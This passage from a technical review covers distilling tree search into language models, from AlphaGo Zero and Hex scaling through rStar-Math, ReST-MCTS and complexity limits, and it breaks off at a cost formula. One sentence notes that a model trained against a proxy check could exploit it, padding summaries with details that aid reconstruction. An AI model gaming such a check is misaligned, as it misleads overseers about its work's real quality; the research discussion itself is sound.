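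They then used the network in the search, adding a bonus to the moves the network rates highly. The bonus shrinks as the search visits those moves. Running the network halved the speed of the search, but the new search won 97% of its games against the old one. Doubling the old search's simulations, which adds about the same amount of time, won only 56% of games against the original.

The training target also mattered. One network learned to predict only the move the search picked, while another learned to predict the share of simulations the search gave each move, by minimising −Σ [*n*(*s*, *a*)/*n*(*s*)] log π(*a* | *s*), where *n*(*s*, *a*) counts the simulations that tried move *a* in position *s*. The two networks predicted the search's choice equally well, but the second was about 50 points stronger on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. It had learned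 which moves were nearly as good as the best one, and the next search can use that information.

The other group, Google DeepMind (2017), announced AlphaGo Zero as a program that learned Go only by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a single network that is both a policy and an evaluator. Given a board position, it outputs a probability *p* for each possible move and an estimate *v* of who will win.

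Before each move, a Monte Carlo search runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest *Q* + *U* until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates once. *Q* is the average value of the positions the search has found beyond a move. *U* is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of earlier visits. The search therefore starts with moves that have a high *P* and turns to others if the positions beyond them have low values. The final visit counts give a new set of move probabilities, π, which usually select much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities, *p*.

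The program plays whole games in this way and then adjusts the network to minimise:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σₐ πₐ log *p*ₐ + *c*‖θ‖²

Here *z* is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The first term trains the evaluator on the actual result, and the second trains the policy to match the search. The third keeps the weights θ small, which limits overfitting. Because the loss includes the actual result, finished games correct an evaluator that overrates certain positions. Chain of Preference Optimization has no such correction because its evaluator is never given a known answer.

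Starting from random weights, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, a more general version, reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours, given only the rules. The same method worked for all three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, so skill at one game did not transfer to another.

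### How much did the networks absorb?

Silver and colleagues also trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, then rated it with and without search:

| Go player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
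| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | 3,055 |

The network alone played its most probable move. Training had made it almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which searched using 176 graphics processors. But with five seconds of search per move, the same network was rated 2,130 Elo points higher. According to the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

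More rounds won't necessarily close this gap, because a better network also makes the search better. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues found that networks from late in training comfortably beat the tree searches from earlier in training. Similarly, a language model's single chain of thought might match the tree search from an earlier round and still be far behind the current one.

Chess provides a test of one very large round of search and distillation. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes networks that learned from Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that relies on search. The training data included 15 billion Stockfish evaluations of individual moves from 10 million games, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years to produce. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, played at grandmaster level without any explicit search, reaching a rating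 of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) calls this a remarkably good approximation of Stockfish, but concludes that "perfect distillation is still beyond reach".

Some of the shortfall came from the training target. *Stop Regressing* (2024) repeats the experiment with a target that spreads each evaluation over neighbouring bins instead of assigning it to one. On 10,000 chess puzzles, this change closed the gap between the searchless network and AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

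Those networks learned to imitate a search that people had built. Leela Chess Zero, an open project, trained its networks with the AlphaZero cycle instead. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines one of them, BT4, which also plays at grandmaster level using only its policy. Both routes can therefore produce very strong play in a single pass.

### Exchanging search for training

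In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search. He trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on Hex boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 and had 2,800 saved versions of them play one another. On the largest board, a player trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well.

A player that needed 60 nodes of search per move could therefore manage with four after ten times the training. This trade-off held down to a search of a single node, where the network was in effect playing alone. At that rate, replacing a 64-node search entirely with training would take about 34 times as much training compute. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training, and suggests that the reason it didn't is that search improves the answer to one position, while training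 has to improve the answers to all of them.

More search also produced diminishing returns. As Jones increased the search from 1 to 512 nodes, the strength of a given network rose quickly at first and then levelled off. A better-trained network levelled off at a higher rating.

The result most relevant to scaling is that the minimum training compute for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. Going from 8 by 8 to 9 by 9 adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty, black or white, so the number of possible arrangements grows by a factor of about 129 million. The cycle of search and training thus avoided nearly all of the growth in the number of positions. But even in this favourable case, compute grew exponentially with difficulty, as measured by the board's width.

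Because Jones trained a new network for each board size, his experiment doesn't show whether a network that had mastered one size could have learned the next with less compute, as the LessWrong proposal requires. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites later work that found similarly smooth gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, so the pattern isn't unique to Hex.

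### What a game provides

A board game has exact rules, so a program can list every legal move and work out the resulting position without error. A language model, by contrast, may make an arithmetic mistake in a reasoning step and build on it in later steps. Simulating games requires almost nothing but computation, which is how AlphaGo Zero could play millions of them in three days. Every finished game also has a definite result that doesn't depend on an evaluator's judgment.

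Games also provide an endless supply of new problems at the right level, because the program plays against itself and so its opponent improves whenever the program does. Once a language model has solved every problem in its training set, someone has to write harder ones and supply the answers.

*Learning to Play* (2026) therefore claims learning and reasoning beyond the human level only in "the narrow domain of combinatorial board games". Math problems with known answers come fairly close to those conditions, and most attempts to repeat the cycle with language models have started with them.

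### Four rounds in mathematics

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, ran four rounds on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. They collected 747,000 problems with final answers. A typical round had these steps:

1. The model runs a Monte Carlo search on each problem. It writes every step in words and in Python, and the program discards steps whose code doesn't run.
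2. The search produces 16 complete solutions. A step gains a point whenever a solution that passes through it reaches the right answer, and loses a point whenever one reaches a wrong answer.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the two correct solutions whose steps scored best.
4. The developer also trains an evaluator on pairs of steps, one that led to a right answer and one that led to a wrong answer. From the third round onwards, this evaluator guides the search that produces the training data.

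In the first round, Guan and colleagues ran the search with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a 236-billion-parameter model, and trained the 7-billion-parameter model on its solutions. In the table, "with search" means that the evaluator guided a search for 8 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, or 16 to each AIME problem, and then picked one.

| Round | Training problems solved | MATH, single chain | MATH, with search | AIME 2024, single chain | AIME 2024, with search |
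|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 58.8% | – | 0% | – |
| 1 | 60% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 67% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 10.0% | 43.3% |
| 3 | 78% | 75.8% | 87.0% | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 90% | 78.4% | 89.4% | 26.7% | 50.0% |

The single chain improved in every round, and its progress hadn't clearly slowed by the fourth. This is the best evidence here that the cycle can work repeatedly for a language model. By the end, the small model's chain beat the much larger model that had taught it at the start on five of seven test sets, so it had done more than copy its teacher. On GSM8K, though, it scored slightly lower at the end (89.7%) than at the start (91.6%).

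Much of the improvement came from the large model. On MATH, the chain gained 10.8 points in the first round, from the large model's solutions, and 8.8 points over the next three rounds, from its own. On the AIME, nearly all of the gain came after the first round, but that test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. Guan and colleagues also tested three other models, but trained them on solutions from the first model's fourth round. Those results show that the solutions are good training data for other models, but not whether the cycle can be repeated with those models.

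The gap in accuracy between a single chain and search persisted, as it had in Go. On MATH it was 11 points after both the third and fourth rounds. Most of the search's improvement came from the evaluator. When Guan and colleagues kept the first-round model but used the fourth-round evaluator, accuracy with search rose from 75.2% to 87.0%, most of the way to the final 89.4%. A single chain can't use the evaluator, which is a separate network, so much of the improvement from the four rounds was unavailable to it.

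Search produced better training data than sampling. A model fine-tuned on solutions from the fourth round's search scored 78.4% on MATH, compared with 73.4% for one fine-tuned on the best ordinary samples from the previous model. On GSM8K the difference was only 0.4 points, similar to Feng and colleagues' result on the same problems. Search seems to help once problems are hard enough that ordinary sampling often fails. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the search had a larger budget on the hardest problems.

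DeepSeek's researchers couldn't get a similar cycle to scale, partly because they found it hard to train a good evaluator. Guan and colleagues trained theirs to predict which of two steps is better instead of how good each one is. That helped only a little, since an evaluator trained on the scores themselves reached 88.2% on MATH. The two groups' results may differ more because of the models they started with. Guan and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model that solved none of the AIME problems, so it had much room to improve, and four rounds didn't bring it to the level at which DeepSeek's evaluator was no longer good enough.

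### Where the gains stopped

Guan and colleagues stopped after four rounds because they had run out of usable problems. In the last round, they gave unsolved problems 64 further simulations and then up to 128, which raised the share of olympiad-level problems solved from 62% to 81%. They then read 20 of the remaining problems, chosen at random, and found that 19 had wrong answers in the dataset. GPT-4 had written many of the remaining problems, and Guan and colleagues had accepted an answer if at least three of GPT-4's ten solutions agreed on it. This check let wrong answers into the training set, and further search could not correct them.

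Other runs lost ground sooner. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, a different team from the one behind Chain of Preference Optimization, ran two rounds on three models. They used known answers and a trained evaluator, and repeated the same training questions, mostly mathematics, in both rounds:

| Model | MATH: before → round 1 → round 2 | Average of three tests: before → round 1 → round 2 |
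|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.8% → 31.4% → 34.3% | 24.8% → 27.6% → 29.0% |
| Mistral-7B, tuned for mathematics | 29.3% → 31.1% → 24.4% | 22.3% → 24.8% → 26.5% |
| SciGLM-6B | 25.2% → 24.9% → 23.9% | 33.6% → 33.8% → 35.9% |

Average scores rose in both rounds, which the researchers describe as continuous improvement. But on MATH, the subject closest to the training questions, two of the three models got worse in the second round and ended with lower scores than they had started with.

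The averages are also less impressive than they look. The other two tests offer four choices per question, so guessing scores about 25%. Mistral's average rose mainly because its score on a set of hard Chinese exam questions went from 9.9% to 26.3%, which suggests that it learned to give its answer in an acceptable form. LLaMA's average after two rounds was 29.0%, the same as the untrained model scored with a few worked examples in its prompt.

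Other repeated runs also suggest that the gains run out early. Chain of Preference Optimization performed best on Bamboogle after two rounds. Reinforcement learning on final answers amounts to the same cycle in thousands of very small rounds, and its gains flatten out too. These runs used different methods and mostly small models, so they don't establish a general limit on the number of rounds.

Loss of diversity is one likely cause. Suppose a model uses an unusual approach in 5% of its solutions to some problem. If a round has 16 independent samples, there is a 44% chance that none of them uses this approach, in which case the model trains only on the usual approaches and the unusual one becomes rarer still. Even if its share stayed at 5%, it would appear in all of four consecutive rounds only about 10% of the time. This would help explain the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw after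 reinforcement learning.

The game programs guarded against this. AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so the search can try any legal move. Anthony and colleagues' search tries every move from the current position at least once, and their apprentice learns from the whole distribution of visits, so it never completely rules out a move. These safeguards depend on a list of legal moves, which a language model doesn't have for the next line of a proof. Adding random noise to its text mostly produces nonsense.

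Checking is the other likely cause. Distillation can improve a model only if something can pick out better solutions than the model usually writes. In *rStar-Math*, the solutions picked by the evaluator still scored 11 points higher on MATH than the model's usual ones after four rounds, so the model could still have learned more from the evaluator. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues also found that choosing among solutions with a trained evaluator reached 48.5% on MATH, compared with 42.5% for a majority vote using the same number of tokens.

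The gap can close from the wrong side, however, when problems get harder. Suppose that a checker accepts every right solution and also 2% of the wrong ones. The share of errors among the accepted solutions depends heavily on how often the model is right:

| Chance that an attempt is right | Share of accepted solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

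A checker that is adequate for one layer of problems can therefore fill the next layer's training data with mistakes. For the cycle to continue, either each round has to raise the model's success rate on the next layer before search begins there, or the checker has to improve along with the model.

### Should each model train the next?

In January 2025, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued in an online discussion that people had missed the main purpose of OpenAI's o-series models. In his view, a model such as o1 matters less as a product than as a source of training data for its successor. His argument runs as follows:

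1. When a model finally stumbles on the right answer after a long search, the developer can remove the dead ends and keep a clean solution.
2. Training on many such solutions gives the next model a better intuition, so it needs less search for the same problems.
3. Extra search helps a fixed model quickly at first, but the benefit soon levels off. Beyond that point, the developer needs a better model to direct the search.
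4. A developer should therefore spend its search compute on producing the next model, and repeat.

If this is right, companies may use their strongest models mostly to generate training data internally, and customers may see only smaller models distilled from them. Gwern compared the public to Go players who never saw AlphaZero partway through its training.

The third step has good support. Jones's curves, which Gwern cites, levelled off in just this way. In Hex, a better network improved a search far more than doubling its simulations did. *rStar-Math* shows the same pattern in language. Going from 8 to 64 solutions per problem raised the final model's MATH score with search from 89.4% to 90.0%, while the fourth round of training had raised the score by 2.4 points. However, that round also took a great deal of search to produce.

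The first step is more doubtful, because a model trained on solutions without dead ends gets no practice in recovering from them. Networks given one attempt at a Countdown game did better when they had that practice in training, and DeepSeek's smaller models learned well from R1's long chains, which kept the changes of approach. But Guan and colleagues trained on clean solutions and their models improved steadily, so a model can evidently improve without that practice for at least a few rounds.

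Gwern later suggested doing this in stages. The developer would first reward any chain, however untidy, that reaches the right answer, because correct answers to hard problems are rare and any further requirement could leave no chains to reward. Once the model succeeds regularly, the developer would gradually penalise length more heavily, so that the model learns to reach the answer in fewer tokens. The short-chain model in *Kimi k1.5* was trained in much the same way and lost some accuracy.

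### Where would the feedback come from?

Another participant in that discussion asked how to tell which of the model's solutions to keep. In chess and Go, the test is who wins the game. Outside games, the participant could think of only a few cases with a similarly clear test, such as simple programs that a computer can run and proofs that a computer can check. For a summary of a book, or a proof in ordinary English, a long search might produce something worse than the model's first attempt, and the developer would have no reliable way to tell.

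Using problems with known answers doesn't remove the difficulty. For example, a program can easily check a model's answer to how many solutions *x*³ + *y*³ + *xyz* = 0 has modulo 17¹⁷, but someone has to work out the right answer first. The participant argued that if people supply the answers, the training is really supervised and can't continue far beyond the hardest problems that people can solve and label.

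Gwern's critics and supporters both brought up *rStar-Math*. Its evaluator scores individual steps without a human, but the scores come from counting which steps led to the known answers, so they depend on information that people had already supplied. The evaluator can usefully apply that information to new problems, but nothing would correct its errors in later rounds. Guan and colleagues stopped when reliable answers ran out, which supports the objection.

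The objection is weaker for some tasks, because checking is often easier than solving even without a proof checker. Participants suggested testing a summary by how well a model can reconstruct the book from it, and testing a simulator by comparing its predictions with measurements. But a model could learn to exploit these checks, for example by including details in a summary that help reconstruct the book but that no reader wants. A sceptic also quoted *Inference Scaling fLaws*, which finds that with a slightly imperfect verifier, performance on many programming tasks peaks and then declines after about ten attempts.

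Formal mathematics comes closest to a game. A proof checker applies exact rules and uses little compute, and a developer can trust every proof that passes, whatever the model's success rate. In the table above, the share of wrong solutions would be zero in every row. The checker also doesn't need a known answer, because it checks the proof itself. A model could in principle prove theorems that no person has proved, and then train on those proofs.

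Even there, two of Go's advantages are missing. The checker doesn't supply new problems of suitable difficulty, as an improving opponent does. It also can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is worth proving, and Gwern himself asked what would distinguish a valuable new theorem from an ugly and useless one. A model rewarded for each new proof could produce trivial theorems indefinitely. One participant thought such theorems would still be good practice, which may be true early in training.

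Gwern largely accepted the objection. He expected the o-series approach to level off because most tasks have no equivalent of the rules of Go, and he didn't expect skill at programming to make a model good at tasks like booking plane tickets. But he thought it possible that training on a wide enough variety of checkable tasks would suddenly produce more general skill, as training on more varied text had done for earlier language models. *ReST-MCTS* provides little evidence either way. After two rounds on mostly mathematical questions, SciGLM's score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 23.7% to 31.8%, but the other two models gained no more than one percentage point.

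## Which searches cannot be compressed into a short chain?

Reliable feedback would keep the cycle of search and distillation going, but it wouldn't guarantee short chains. Some searches require work that training can't remove, and theorists have partly worked out which ones.

### What complexity theory rules out

P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. One example is the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem,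 and most computer scientists believe that none exists, which is equivalent to believing that P ≠ NP.

Nearly all language models are transformers, which do a polynomial amount of work for each token. If the chain also has polynomial length, the total work is polynomial, so the chain can solve only problems in P. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits Merrill and Sabharwal with proving that polynomial-length chains can solve exactly the problems in P. So unless P = NP, no training can produce a model that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a polynomial-length chain. Training a separate model for each problem size probably wouldn't help. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), polynomial-length chains could then solve the problems in a larger class, P/poly, but most computer scientists doubt that P/poly contains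 any NP-hard problems.

Chain length also matters for problems in P. A transformer that answers without a chain can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by shallow circuits that do nearly everything in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a chain adds little power if its length grows with the logarithm of the input's length, and much more if it grows in proportion to the input's length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with a chain of *T* steps can compute anything a circuit of size *T* can. When each step of a calculation depends on the one before, a developer can't expect training to eliminate all the steps.

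The NP-hardness limit applies to tree search as well as to a single chain. A tree search that keeps five candidates per level does a polynomial amount of work, so it can't solve every instance either. The limit therefore gives no reason to expect a distilled chain to perform worse than a tree search that is practical to run.

It also concerns the worst-case instances, while distillation only has to work on problems that come up in practice. If all the items in a knapsack problem weigh the same, you can sort them by value and take the best ones until the bag is full. Real problems may have structure that is less obvious but that a model can still learn. However, Merrill and Sabharwal caution that proofs about what a transformer can compute don't show that it will learn to compute it.

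### Easy steps and hard steps

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that search, reinforcement learning and distillation can each help in a simplified model of reasoning. Each state in the model is a statement, and a chain of thought moves at random from state to state. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, connect states within a dense cluster. Hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, are rare links between clusters. There are *K* clusters of up to *M* states each, and when a hard step is available, the chain takes it with a small probability of about ε.

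The results rest on these assumptions:

- Within a cluster, the chain mixes quickly and visits every state about equally often.
- Each cluster has few exits, with at most one hard link between any two clusters.
- A typical problem requires a number of hard steps proportional to *K*.
- From any cluster, the chain has a reasonable chance of reaching any other before it returns to where it started.
- For distillation only, all hard links into a cluster arrive at the same state, from which the exits are easy to reach.

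The original model spends about 1/*M* of its time at an exit and leaves through it with probability ε, so leaving a cluster takes about *M*/ε steps. It has to do this about *K* times, for a total of about *KM*/ε steps.

To find the hard links, the search starts several walks from a random state and records the states they all visit early on, which identifies the cluster. It then lets the walks continue until they leave the cluster, and marks each step that leaves as a hard link. After about *K* log *K* repetitions, it has very probably found every hard link. It needs no verifier, because it identifies hard steps by how rarely they occur. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the search takes about as long as the original model needs to solve one problem, so the time it saves could make up for the time it takes by the second problem.

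The developer can use the list of hard links in three ways. An outside program can consult it during generation and make those steps more likely. Reinforcement learning can build the same preference into the model, raising ε to nearly 1/*M*, apart from logarithmic factors, while barely changing its other behaviour. Or the developer can distil the system into a much smaller model that treats each cluster as a single state and learns only how to move between clusters. With 20 clusters of 100 states and a one-in-a-billion chance of taking a hard step, the chains compare as follows:

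| Chain | Expected steps | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | *KM*/ε | 2 trillion |
| With the list of hard links, or after reinforcement learning | *KM*² | 200,000 |
| Distilled model, moves between clusters only | *K* | 20 |

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which could change the first two rows by a factor of several hundred. The last row also leaves out the easy steps, which a weaker model could fill in. The distilled chain no longer depends on ε, so it doesn't matter how unlikely the hard steps were at first. It still has to take the hard steps, and since the problems require a number of them proportional to *K*, no chain could be much shorter.

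Kim and colleagues also prove a negative result. They attach an operation to each hard link and ask the learner for the combined result along a path, which requires identifying the hard links. Standard gradient methods can't learn this in polynomial time from only a finished path and its immediate surroundings, because a hard link looks like any other unlikely step at that range. The learner has to explore the whole cluster to tell them apart, so in this task a successful path alone doesn't contain what the model needs to learn.

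The strongest assumption is that every problem uses the same fixed set of clusters and links, and that the model learned all of them in pretraining with the right probabilities. That may be reasonable for school algebra, where a few dozen techniques solve most problems, but it is much less plausible for research, where the missing step may be one the model has never learned.

### What a model can learn from its own best answers

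Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, make weaker assumptions about the problems and ask how many samples a model needs to improve without outside feedback. The model scores its own answers, and training shifts it towards the highest-scoring ones, a process they call sharpening. In their main analysis, the score is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer, so the best answer *y*\* to a question *x* is the most probable one.

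A sharpened model gives *y*\* a probability above one half. Every prefix of *y*\* then also has a probability above one half, so the model can produce *y*\* in a single chain, instead of many, by choosing the most probable token at each step.

How hard it is to get there depends on the coverage coefficient:

*C* = average over questions of 1/π(*y*\* | *x*)

Here π is the model before training. Suppose it gives the best answer a 10% chance on half of the questions and a 0.1% chance on the other half. Then *C* is the average of 10 and 1,000, or 505, and the harder half accounts for nearly all of it. Ignoring constants, fine-tuning on the best of many samples takes about *C*/*u* samples per question, where *u* is the share of questions on which the developer will accept failure. If *u* is 10%, that is about 5,000 samples per question. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, no method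 that only samples from the model and checks its probabilities can do much better.

In the earlier 50-step example, 1/π is about 70,000 at 80% accuracy per step and 13 at 95%. Distilling a search can therefore take very many samples even when the final chain would be short.

There are two ways around the bound. Choosing the number of samples separately for each question reduces the total number of samples, and reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can avoid depending on coverage if the family of possible models has suitable structure. Whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities is disputed, and the answer may therefore depend partly on how well the training explores.

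The theory also assumes that the network can represent the sharpened behaviour, and here Huang and colleagues distinguish parallel from serial computation. Training can move parallel computation into the model, such as choosing the best of 1,000 independent samples, but earlier theory shows that it can't in general remove serial computation, such as a chain of 1,000 dependent steps. A tree search contains both kinds, and training can remove the alternatives considered at each step more readily than the steps along the successful path.

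Sharpening also can't correct a model whose most probable answer is wrong, though it does seem useful in practice. In tests on seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 answers often beat choosing the most probable token at each step, and fine-tuning preserved some of the gain.

### When the chain has to be long

On some problems, a model that leaves the search out of its chain has to guess, and the number of guesses it needs grows exponentially. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) study this in *Let Me Think!* using graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. The model receives a list of links in random order, a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to say which destination can be reached from the starting point.

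Their first theorem compares one chain of polynomial length with a majority vote over polynomially many chains of fixed length. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the long chain can always solve the problem, while the vote is barely more accurate than a coin toss.

Mirtaheri and colleagues' later theorems assume that each step of a chain can only look up the neighbours of one point. In a "bridge" graph, the route to the destination has *d* stages, each with a short path of *l* links and a long path of 2*l*. The shortest route has *dl* links, but a chain that can't tell which path is shorter takes the long one half the time, so its route averages 1.5*dl*. If the developer limits the chain to slightly less than that average, its chance of arriving shrinks exponentially with *d*, and a vote needs exponentially many chains to compensate. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't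 proved real transformers are limited to one lookup per step.

They also trained small four-layer networks on bridge graphs with an additional dead end at each stage. One network learned from depth-first searches, another from only the successful path in each search, and a third from shortest paths. All three saw the same number of training tokens. On graphs with five stages, the first network found a valid route every time, the second did so 11% of the time, and the third never did.

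The third network picked branches at random because it couldn't identify the short one. With *d* stages, random picks would follow the shortest route once in 3 × 4ᵈ⁻¹ attempts on average, which is once in 768 for five stages and once in about 786,000 for ten. This search doesn't compress into a short chain because nothing near a junction indicates which branch is short.

The second network improved with the cycle of sampling and fine-tuning. On three-stage graphs, four rounds of training on its own verified chains raised its success rate from 21% to 92%, and its chains grew longer. Occasionally the network had taken a wrong turn and recovered, and training reinforced the recovery. Distillation here shifted the network from guessing a short path to writing out a search it could carry out reliably.

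Language model results favor long chains over voting on some tasks. *L1* (2025) reports that one longer chain almost always did better than a majority vote over several short chains at the same token budget. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that voting can't match a chain of thought on tasks that require many steps in order, though voting is competitive in mathematics. The advantage of one long chain probably depends on the depth of the problem, as it did in Qin and colleagues' experiments.

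Compressing reasoning into too few steps can also increase error for statistical reasons. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat each step as a choice among *m* options, with an error proportional to *m*^(2/*d*), where *d* here is the number of dimensions along which the data vary. If *d* is 4, choosing directly among 1,000 answers gives an error proportional to 31.6, while three choices among ten options each give a total of at most 9.5 on the same scale. The ideal number of options per step is *e*^(*d*/2), or about seven in this example. Adding redundant steps beyond the ideal depth can increase the error again.

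### Searching inside the network

A model can also do part of a search internally before it writes a token. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a graph, a start and a goal, and trained them to output the next point on a path between the two. The models couldn't write anything first, so they had to do the whole search internally. The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of search steps needed to distinguish the right branch from the wrong ones.

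Random graphs rarely require a lookahead of more than a step or two, and networks trained on them failed when they had to look further. Saparov and colleagues then generated graphs with evenly distributed lookaheads and no useful shortcuts. After training on 883 million of these examples, with up to 41 points each, a six-layer network solved new graphs almost perfectly. A network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 also handled lookaheads of 13 and 14, but failed beyond 14.

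The researchers examined the successful networks, which compress an entire search into one token, and found that they search from every point at once. For each point, the network stores a set of points reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. A set can double in size at every layer, so the range of the search can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

But the networks learned this less reliably as the graphs grew. The researchers trained an eight-layer network from 14 random starting points at each graph size, and the share that learned the training task approached zero as size increased. Larger networks showed no clear advantage on graphs of up to 31 points. Training on written depth-first searches made the task easier, and three layers were enough at every size tested, but these networks also learned less reliably as the graphs grew. Larger versions learned from fewer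 examples but used more computation overall.

These networks were tiny, and the researchers note that much larger models or a gradual curriculum might do better. Later work suggests that the training data caused at least part of the problem. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, prove that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can handle graphs in which connected points are at most 3ᴸ links apart, or 81 for four layers. It learns the exact method if most training graphs are within that limit, but training on too many larger graphs leads it to guess from how many links each point has. When the team left out the larger graphs, ordinary transformers also learned the exact method.

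Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from carefully chosen examples. They also construct networks of *k* layers that look 1 + 2*ᵏ*⁻³ steps ahead, which is 129 steps for ten layers, but their proof of learning covers only two layers. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a model trained on trees of depth one and then depth two can learn a search that also works on deeper trees. Gradually increasing the difficulty of the training problems seems to matter as much as network size.

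### What makes a search compressible

*Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar, 2026) tests language models on planning problems that can be made larger at will, such as knapsack problems and role assignment. A program checks whether each step is allowed and scores the finished plan.

If the best plan is equally likely to be any of *N* candidates and the search has gathered *I* bits of information about which one it is, the chance of naming it is provably at most (*I* + 1)/log₂ *N*. An even chance of success therefore requires at least about 9 bits for a million candidates and 19 for a trillion. Because the information needed grows much more slowly than the number of candidates, the search could still be compressed into a short chain if each step narrows the possibilities substantially. The bound doesn't show how much computation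 it takes to obtain that information.

Searches can need more tries when they don't discard recognisable dead ends. Astorga and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model without further training to compare searches with and without a program that discards illegal steps. The study's effective branching factor is roughly the number of tries a search needs to find a plan within 5% of the best. With the checks, and with duplicate steps merged, it was 15 for Monte Carlo search and 13 for beam search. Without the checks, it rose to 26 for Monte Carlo search and 53 for beam search.

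Feedback on partial plans can also make training more effective. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on new four-step problems with several kinds of feedback, then let it solve unseen ones without search:

| Training | Knapsack, near-best plan in one attempt | Role assignment, near-best plan in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Fine-tuning on plans selected by final score | 7.0% | 3.3% |
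| Reinforcement learning on the final score | 7.5% | 10.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with every step ranked by an exact solver | 19.2% | 10.5% |

Before training, eight attempts found a near-best plan for 17% of knapsack problems and 11% of role assignments. After training with the solver's feedback, one attempt did about as well as eight had before. But the feedback helped much more with knapsack than with role assignment, where training on the final score alone worked nearly as well.

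For distillation to save work on new problems, the search also has to find structure that recurs in them. In a separate test, Astorga and colleagues trained the same model on role assignment and gave it partly completed solutions to continue. It improved at all four difficulty levels and on two kinds of problem it hadn't trained on, a logic task and machine scheduling. Training on mathematics or programming made little difference, although those runs used different amounts of data. Some of what the model learned from role assignment evidently applied to planning in general.

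None of this helps unless the model already gives good steps some probability. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to fit shapes onto a grid, using 4,000 examples in each of three curricula. The table shows how often it succeeded at least once in eight attempts:

| Test problems | Before training | Easy examples only | Hardest examples only | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
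| Easiest | 4.4% | 32.4% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| Second-hardest | 5.3% | 17.1% | 3.6% | 22.5% |
| Hardest | 1.2% | 2.5% | 0.4% | 5.2% |

Training only on the hardest problems taught the model nothing useful, probably because it found too few good solutions to learn from. Starting with easier problems made the model more likely to produce good steps by the time it reached the harder problems, as the theory of coverage suggests. But even after the full curriculum, the model solved only about one in twenty of the hardest problems with eight attempts.

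## What would training and use cost if distillation works, and if it fails?

A developer who distils a search has to run it in advance, and users may still have to search afterwards if the model has learned only part of what the search found. In the illustrative cost model below, the timings for a single round come from an experiment, but the depths and branching factors for repeated rounds are simple values chosen to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

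### When a single round pays for itself

Suppose that a developer searches *n* training questions at a cost of *t* each and then spends *T* on fine-tuning. The distilled chain costs *c* per question. Distillation has paid for itself after *N* questions if:

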